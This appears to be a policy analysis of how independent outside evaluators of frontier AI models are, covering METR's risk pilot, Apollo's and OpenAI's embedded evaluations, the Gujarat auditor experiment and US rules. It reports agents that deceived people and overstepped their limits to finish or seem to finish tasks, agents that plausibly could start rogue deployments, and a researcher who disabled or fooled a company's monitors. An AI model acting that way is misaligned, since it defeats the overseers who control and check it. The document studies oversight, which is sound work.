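| **Selection:** who picks the evaluator? | An outside body picks, for a fixed term | The company picks, one model at a time |
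| **Payment:** who supplies money, computing and jobs? | Independent funds cover the costs; staff declare shares, close ties and job offers | The fee depends on the result, or one company supplies most of the income |
| **Scope:** who decides what to examine? | The evaluator sets the questions and can follow up whatever it finds | The company picks the tests, the dates and the model version |
| **Redaction:** what can the company remove? | Only information in categories agreed beforehand; the report marks every cut | Anything, with no sign that something is missing |
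| **Publication:** who approves the report? | The company can correct facts by a fixed date, and the evaluator decides | The company can delay or block the report |
| **Exit:** what happens if someone withdraws? | The evaluator announces it and gives the reason | Nobody outside finds out |

How evaluators are selected matters most, because it can undermine their independence in other respects. An evaluator with full control over its own report has little practical freedom if using that control would stop it from being chosen to evaluate the next model.

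### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is a good case for applying the checklist because METR was unusually open about its terms. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR studied the companies' best internal models and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored those models, then wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which came out in May.

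METR grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for starting small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made these deployments very hard to stop.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, summarises the supporting findings, some of which were embarrassing for the companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and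 brainstorming. METR also knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

The pilot does well on publication because the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Under earlier agreements, METR had needed approval for certain evaluation reports.

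The evidence on redaction is more mixed. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. The report states that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to the conclusions. METR also disclosed that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and the text does not show where. Trusting the report's statement about redactions therefore requires trusting METR's judgement of what is important.

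The exit terms are the weakest part. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. All four named companies stayed, but a reader cannot tell whether a fifth started and left. Such withdrawals can distort the results of a series of reports. Suppose 20% of the companies that begin such an assessment have a serious problem, and half of those withdraw when they see their private report. Only about 11% of the companies in the published reports would then have a serious problem.

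METR decided what questions to ask and ran its own tests, but it depended on the companies for information about how they used and monitored their agents. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose. Both METR and the companies took part voluntarily. The three weeks inside Anthropic came about separately, at an Anthropic employee's suggestion.

METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment.

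Any careful writer drops weak and irrelevant claims, so METR may have done no harm by dropping them, provided it was equally quick to drop weak claims that flattered a company. METR doesn't mention doing so. The lack of comparisons between companies may be a bigger loss, because a government or a customer would want to know which of the four had the worst monitoring, and a report designed to avoid that question protects that company.

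### METR's defence and its critics

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures. Its strongest argument is that it takes no funding from AI companies. Its money comes mainly from donations by foundations, pooled funds, individuals and AISI, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is about seven times the regular annual budget of the American government's testing centre, so a company could not pressure METR by withholding a fee.

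METR does accept "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are the pieces of text that companies count to charge for the use of a model, so METR is getting free computing. With its $71 million, METR could presumably buy a lot of tokens for public models, but it can't buy any for a model that isn't on sale.

METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy that promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any that remain in the relevant assessment. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has publicly addressed two personal conflicts. In a forum comment, Barnes reported selling an entire holding of OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict. Barnes had also signed OpenAI's exit agreement, which banned criticism of the company, but understood from later legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. Outsiders still can't check everything, because METR's secrecy rules cover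 more than the models. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that they also cover funding and relationships with the companies.

Critics think personal ties matter more than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that its office is in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail a similar test. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

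Careers also connect the organisations. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces some of the links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds are among METR's donors. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another Forum member. None of these links is improper in itself, but they weaken the case for treating the twelve as separate opinions. The case for treating METR and AISI as separate is also weaker because one helps to fund the other.

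Other critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. Ties to a movement that worries about catastrophe might make an evaluator too severe, just as friendship with company staff might make it too lenient. The two pressures won't fully cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still go easy on the company that gives it access.

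METR's published work is some evidence against severe capture. A severely captured evaluator would be unlikely to tell the public that it had fooled Anthropic's monitors, or later that OpenAI's monitors had gaps. The Hugging Face breach in July also fits METR's conclusion that agents could start acting without permission, although the agents involved were newer than the ones METR had assessed. Capture would more likely affect what METR left out, which outsiders can't see.

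METR's dependence on one company is easier to measure. From October 2025 to early November 2026, its updates list ten reviews, evaluations and monitoring tests each covering a single developer's work, seven for Anthropic and three for OpenAI. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would lose most of that work but no income.

Anthropic has since announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This access is far better than a week with a model's answers. But Anthropic still picks the evaluator, and it also wrote the definition of independence, which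 rules out holding Anthropic equity or depending on the company financially or operationally. The METR team might not meet the operational requirement, because it needs Anthropic's offices, computers and permission to do its job.

This is still a more formal relationship than METR used to have. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement that described METR's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, without any formal commitment to give it access. In September 2026, the companies pledged to the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so a company that drops METR now has to find someone else. Anthropic already has other options, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

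### Commercial and government evaluators

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. It believes that evaluation should grow into an industry like older, larger ones, where paying for such work is normal. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and outside its contracts with the organisations it evaluates, it takes no grants or investments from them. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on that company's evaluation.

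These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but a firm still has an incentive to please its client to win the next contract, because the client can pay a fixed fee in full and then hire someone else. Having many clients would help, since a firm that earns only 5% of its income from a developer can risk annoying it. But there are only about five frontier developers, so a firm that specialises in testing their models can't easily keep its income from each one that low. A big consulting firm can, but it may hope to sell the same developer other services.

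Government evaluators are the most financially independent of developers, because taxpayers fund them. But as with other evaluators, developers still choose whether to let them test a model before release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, weeks after AISI had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. This may not have been a punishment, but other evaluators will have noticed that it followed the report.

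A government also has its own interests. It may want its country's AI companies to succeed, or to keep a model's hacking abilities secret so it can use them. In June, the administration, not a developer, took away the American centre's freedom to publish model assessments. An evaluator can therefore be independent of the companies and still be unable to warn the public.

| What to check | METR's pilot | Apollo Research | Government institutes |
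|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Companies volunteered | Clients decide whether to hire it | Companies agree to take part and can decline |
| Payment | No company money, but free tokens | Market-rate fees, never tied to the result | Taxpayers |
| Scope | METR's questions, partly answered with the companies' information | Depends on the contract | Often national security; details mostly unpublished |
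| Redaction | Companies could remove their non-public information | Apollo removes sensitive information; clients' rights unclear | Classified findings stay secret |
| Publication | No company approval of the public report | Varies by project; most restricted by default | AISI publishes some findings; the American centre cannot publish model assessments |
| Exit | Silent withdrawal allowed | Unclear | A company can leave an institute out without explaining why |

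The number of independent observers depends heavily on the test of independence. The middle estimate for GPT-6 Astra was 74 people outside OpenAI. If OpenAI paid the contracted experts, and Apollo and Gray Swan charged for their work, then OpenAI was paying for the work of 41 of them. That leaves 33, of whom 28 worked for the British or American government. If independence also requires that OpenAI could not have turned the observer away, the count is zero.

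Companies can narrow the scope of an evaluation after promising a wide one. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the assessors OpenAI chose in November, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. But OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting its commitments to the White House and did not mention Sam Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz therefore suspects the company is retreating from that promise, though the programme is only in its first phase.

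### The benchmark OpenAI paid for

Money can also affect a test before anyone runs it. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but the public did not learn this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on FrontierMath.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them all. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside as a check. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but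 received only ahead of the o3 announcement.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who the sponsor was. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a post summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch later admitted that the agreement did not forbid telling them an AI company was paying. But in the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it was "contractually limited" in what it could disclose. Both statements can be true if Epoch was free to mention a sponsor but not to name it.

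OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. These accounts contain no evidence that it broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to tell and didn't know there was anything to ask about.

The 50 reserved problems would help, but mainly against large distortions. Suppose a model can solve a quarter of problems like these. With 250 problems in one group and 50 in the other, its two scores could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points through luck alone:

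$$2 \times \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{250} + \tfrac{1}{50}\right)} \approx 0.13$$

A company that gained five points from having seen the solutions would probably not stand out.

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than danger, so an inflated score hurts nobody directly. A safety test with the same terms would be worse, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to look safe on them. Epoch would score well on the checklist for publishing results but badly for payment. A reader in November 2024 could not have filled in the payment row at all, so sponsorship terms should be made public before any scores are published.

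### Changing who pays the auditor

The best experiment on auditors' independence took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when the factories no longer chose or paid these auditors.

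Under the old system's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

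The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, in which they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

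The engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The percentages below follow from the researchers' estimates. The last row assumes that auditors did not report clean readings as dirty.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
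| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a report of compliance was false | 34% | 8% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, reported readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it.

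Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely plants' readings vary). Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the clearest improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system enlarge the average effect, and limiting the weight of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

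This pattern probably arose because only the worst polluters had reason to fear an accurate report. The regulator rarely closed plants that were slightly over the limit, but it threatened or ordered a shutdown in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since auditors could have taken the money and kept reporting as before. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the people checking them might start to collude over a longer period.

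### What Gujarat can teach AI evaluators

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the plant had not chosen or paid them. So it is more useful to ask who can replace an evaluator's staff than whether they are honest. The failure of Gujarat's three-year limit also suggests that rotation alone is not enough. If each new auditor wants to be hired, a company can replace one lenient auditor with another.

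Random assignment is much harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, with similar qualifications and hundreds of similar plants to visit. AI has perhaps a handful of organisations that could assess a frontier model for sabotage, and about five developers to assess. A specialist in biological risk can't be randomly assigned to do a hacking specialist's work. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company's internal systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated clients, which would give an AI evaluator more time to understand the company but also more time to become friends with its staff.

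A central fund would help commercial evaluators like Apollo more than METR, which already operates without the companies' fees. METR depends on developers for access, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the firms they audited for fees. Applying the lesson from Gujarat would mean having someone other than the developer decide who gets access.

The check on accuracy is the hardest part to transfer to AI evaluation. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, typically about ten days after the auditor, and compared their numbers with a legal limit. There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI agent "plausibly" has a motive to go rogue. Two honest evaluators could disagree, and their disagreement wouldn't show which of them deserved a bonus. Paying them to agree could make things worse, because each would try to guess the other's answer.

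A second team could check parts of an AI evaluation. It could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same saved version of the model, or regrade a fifth of the transcripts without seeing the first team's grades. This would catch invented or carelessly scored results, but not tests that nobody thought to run or claims that the evaluator chose to leave out.

Random checks also work better on auditors who produce many readings. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and the engineers repeat 20% of all readings at random, the chance of catching at least one is 89%. An evaluator who publishes a handful of reports a year and slants one of them would face only a 20% chance of having it rechecked. With so few reports, it would be affordable to check them all if the developer let a second team in.

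Having few evaluators can give each one more reason to protect its reputation, as Duflo and colleagues point out about auditors in concentrated markets. METR, for example, would lose a great deal if someone caught it hiding a danger. But Duflo and colleagues also note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without oversight. Reputation keeps evaluators honest only if someone eventually finds out the truth. That is harder with AI than with pollution, where a factory's neighbours can test the river, because nobody outside an AI company can rerun an assessment of a model that the company has since withdrawn.

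## Adding observers and weighing the costs

Most plans for wider oversight of unreleased models would let existing observers see more rather than add new ones. METR and Apollo Research, which already test models before release, take part in several of the arrangements below. Counting every announced partnership as new outside observers would therefore overstate their number, although the same people may learn much more.

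| Change | Whom it adds | Grade of visibility | Who selects them | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, deeper tests | Mostly existing testers, with more time | 2 | The developer | Detection |
| Evaluators inside the company | Small teams from outside groups | 2 and 3, perhaps 4 | The developer | Detection and groupthink |
| Outside review of unredacted risk reports | A few expert readers | 3 | The developer | Groupthink |
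| Independent incident investigation | Investigators, after something goes wrong | 2 and 3, for past events | The developer, so far | Groupthink and repeated failures of detection |
| Reports to government on internal models | Officials | 3 if they get the full findings, none if they get a summary | The law | Capture |
| Compulsory audits | Professional auditors | 3, perhaps 2 | Depends on the law | Capture |

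### More time and the full findings

Longer outside tests would be the easiest change, because companies and testers already know how to arrange short ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the level of access to the model. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a significant jump in ability. They would reserve white-box access for models far beyond their predecessors, or cases where the release decision depends on the result. They also want testers to keep access to a version after a newer one replaces it. A second team could then repeat the work, and the developer couldn't publish only its best runs without being detected.

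Testers can still miss risks even with more time to examine a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the facts of the breach support it.

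Reviewers of unredacted risk reports examine the company's reasoning. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and these have included substantive criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

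An outsider is well placed to spot this kind of weakness. When a company writes the questions, collects the answers and interprets them, nobody involved has much reason to notice that the questions were poor.

However, the reviews tend to come late. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) came out five weeks later, on 12 March. Both versions of the report that METR reviewed were also dated after the launch, the first on 11 February and the second on 3 March. Someone who first sees the full findings after launch may improve the next report, but doesn't count as an observer of that model before release.

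### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training and question the people who build it. The heads of several AI companies endorsed the idea in September 2026 as the first step in "pacing the frontier", a plan to control the speed of AI development. In coverage of Anthropic's S-1, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic would carry out this step alone but would take the others only if the whole industry did.

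Anthropic has started. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Company | Evaluator | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people in its offices since October |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Partnership announced on 18 September |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Working with Anthropic as an evaluator by October |
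| Anthropic | Hugging Face | Early discussions in October |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Agreed: six people for four months |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Agreed: six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | METR | One assessment of a training run agreed; one of monitoring agreed in outline |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Agreed: interpretability researchers to study training runs |

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than the access Sam Altman promised, but some of them go well beyond pre-release testing. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. This includes misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well the company's internal alignment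 tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. The review could catch a bad test before dozens of people rely on it.

Apollo's team will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends trying to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims in this way. This approach gives a team of six a manageable job and lets readers see which claims failed. But a danger the claims don't cover may get no attention, so it matters who writes the claims.

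The terms on publication are better than those of METR's pilot in early 2026, when a company could withdraw silently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits of its work as essential to the deal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

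Mowshowitz quotes a special rule for conversations with staff. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also prevents employees from warning the public through an evaluator unless there is other evidence or the company confirms the claim.

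A company can still withhold much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted this evidence differently, but they cannot see it.

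More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It asks that no frontier company own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its reward depend on the findings. It also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other and with employees. That would help against groupthink, since a single evaluator who works alongside staff for months may come to share their assumptions.

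Two of the eight arrangements fit these conditions poorly. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. Goodfire may be very good at finding problems, but it adds less independence than the other three.

The other is Accenture, which helps businesses deploy AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. At that minimum, Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, 20 times the regular budget of the US government's testing centre. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be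 better.

### Incident investigations and reports to government

After the Hugging Face breach, the outside investigators had little time and, until near the end, incomplete data. An agreement made before the next incident could prevent both problems. In July, METR outlined the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share the findings. The most useful terms would probably be full records from the start and the right to examine events before the period the company considers relevant. A standing body could also choose the investigators, so that a company under scrutiny does not pick them in the middle of a crisis.

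Reports to government can reach people the developer did not choose. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system that would send different information to different recipients. Governments would receive everything, including details of current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards, including near misses. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive any, which would give them a reason to join.

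Kolt and colleagues also want government recipients to have good security, technical competence, the authority to respond, and independence. Few agencies have all of these. An office with no staff who can question a report increases the number of readers but adds little oversight.

Stix and colleagues proposed that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant agencies. In return, the government might offer help with security or access to energy. Sharing the card would give officials information early enough to act, but a deal that benefits both sides could also make the government less willing to criticise the companies.

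### The rules on 5 December 2026

No rule now in force in the United States requires developers to let outsiders test unreleased models. The table lists binding laws separately from promises.

| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
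| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding law | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
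| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary; some at work, others agreed or under discussion | Terms vary by company |
| Altman's "employee-like access" | Promised, not yet delivered in full | Wider access than OpenAI's first phase |

SB 53's reports on internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries don't give officials direct visibility, so the law adds nobody to the count. It does require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A headcount in those disclosures would replace much of the guesswork in an estimate, but the law doesn't require one.

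The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, would help only after a company had noticed one. Anthropic took months to find the break-ins by its own models, and the deadline would not have shortened that search.

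Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. How much the auditors add will depend on what they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An annual visit to check paperwork would be near the bottom of that scale and could miss a model that a company trained, used internally and replaced between visits. And if developers choose and pay their own auditors, requiring audits won't remove the incentive that spoiled the audits in Gujarat.

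The EU Code asks its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's most serious risks. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for a company that searches properly but finds no suitable evaluator. Because of the second exception, the shortage of evaluators has legal as well as practical consequences. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, which is why Charnock and colleagues devised their levels of access.

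The nearest deadline in the United States is 31 December. Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by that date, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before there are agreed standards to check against.

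Hiring an auditor also doesn't mean anyone has looked at a model yet. If each of the six companies took on a team of six, that would be 36 people, about an eighth of the estimated 271 outside observers in 2026. Some of those 36 would already be in that estimate.

Stronger rules may follow. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, with substantial financial backing from the company. In September, the sponsors of three state laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Neither the proposal nor the statement is binding on companies.

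### The case for a small group

Every organisation with access gives attackers another place to break in. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents from the spring that METR considered near misses.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the software, which AI had helped to write, silently switched off the login check. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account for public models, got it, and over three weeks stole usage worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work involves heavy use and strange errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to cause alarm and no spending limit.

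In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally put some sensitive model data in a database that outsiders could reach through a flaw in a public website. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had briefly probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or obtained any private data.

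METR believes that nobody got anything sensitive in either case. Its internal barriers helped in March, because the researcher whose server the attacker entered had no access to secret models. But the barriers also keep most of METR's staff from seeing any one model, so METR gets some of its security by having fewer observers. In May the barrier failed because data ended up on the wrong side of it. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones, which a smaller evaluator might struggle to afford.

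The number of organisations may matter more for security than the number of people. If each outside organisation had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10% with five organisations and about 18% with ten. Ten more testers at an organisation that already has access would add less risk than one tester at each of ten new organisations, but they would be more likely to share the same blind spots.

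Companies can reduce the risk without turning people away. Testers can study some of a model's internals through an interface without holding its weights. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of every file a tester opens, and supervised reading rooms. Embedded evaluators can use the company's own equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, so a weakness in the evaluator's servers matters less.

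Some findings are dangerous in themselves. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but both have brought forward to the first half of 2027 their own move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

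Secrecy makes sense here because publishing the methods could help attackers before anyone has had time to switch. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. So a few qualified people in government could check the claim without making the details public. But if two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third might too, so secrecy may only give people more time to switch.

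This argument covers much less information than companies might like. Instructions for breaking a code are useful to an attacker, but a transcript of a model cheating on a test, or a record of how long staff took to respond to an alert, usually isn't. Companies may have good commercial reasons to keep such records private, but they shouldn't describe those reasons as public safety.

Commercial secrecy can still have some safety value. If Anthropic's redacted evidence would have sped up its rivals, publishing it could have made the race between companies worse. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that its research was moving dangerously fast. An evaluator with full access could partly address this problem by reporting which conclusions rest on hidden evidence.

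Outside testing also takes up staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and check reports for secrets. If six outside groups each needed half of one employee's time for a month, that would be three person-months, or 5% of that month's work by OpenAI's estimated 60 risk testers. Deeper access would take more time. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that the company doesn't have to negotiate each test from scratch.

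### Ten testers for a week or two for a month

Suppose a developer can add either ten outside testers with a week of black-box access or two with a month of deeper access. The two options take similar amounts of testers' time, ten and eight person-weeks. The better choice depends on what kind of danger the model poses.

Call a danger visible if it can show up in the model's answers during an ordinary test. Call it hidden if finding it takes training records, the model's internals or a test the model does not recognise. Assume that each of the ten has a 20% chance of finding a given visible danger and no chance of finding a hidden one. Each of the two has a 40% chance with a visible danger and a 30% chance with a hidden one. Within each type, the testers succeed or fail independently. If *h* is the share of dangers that are hidden, the chances of finding a danger picked at random are

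$$P_{\text{ten}} = (1-h)(1-0.8^{10}) \approx 0.89(1-h)$$

$$P_{\text{two}} = (1-h)(1-0.6^2) + h(1-0.7^2) = 0.64 - 0.13h$$

If every danger is visible, the ten testers do better than the two, by 89% to 64%. The two start to do better when about a third of the dangers are hidden, and they lead by about 58% to 45% when half are. That one-third threshold changes a lot when the assumptions are varied one at a time.

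| Assumption | Two testers are better if the hidden share is above |
|---|---|
| As above | 33% |
| The ten use such similar tests that they are worth only five | 6% |
| A hidden danger does twice as much harm as a visible one | 20% |
| Deeper access gives only a 10% chance of finding a hidden danger | 57% |
| The two always find the same things | 62% |
| Dangers are spread evenly over ten fields, and each tester knows a different one | 67% |

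The last row is the best argument for having more testers, because two people can't be experts in biology, hacking and eight other subjects, however long they stay. The row about similar tests is the best argument against it. If the ten testers' work overlapped so much that they were worth only four independent testers, the two would do better even when the dangers are visible.

The better choice also depends on who has already tested the model. Suppose 10% of its dangers are hidden at the start. If no outsider has tested it, the ten newcomers are the better choice, by 80% to 63%. But after 20 independent black-box testers have had their week, they will have found nearly all the visible dangers, and about 91% of those remaining will be hidden. The two testers with deeper access are then far more useful. If the earlier 20 used such similar tests that they found only as much as five independent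 testers would, about 25% of the remaining dangers would be hidden, and ten newcomers would still be the better choice, provided they brought different tests.

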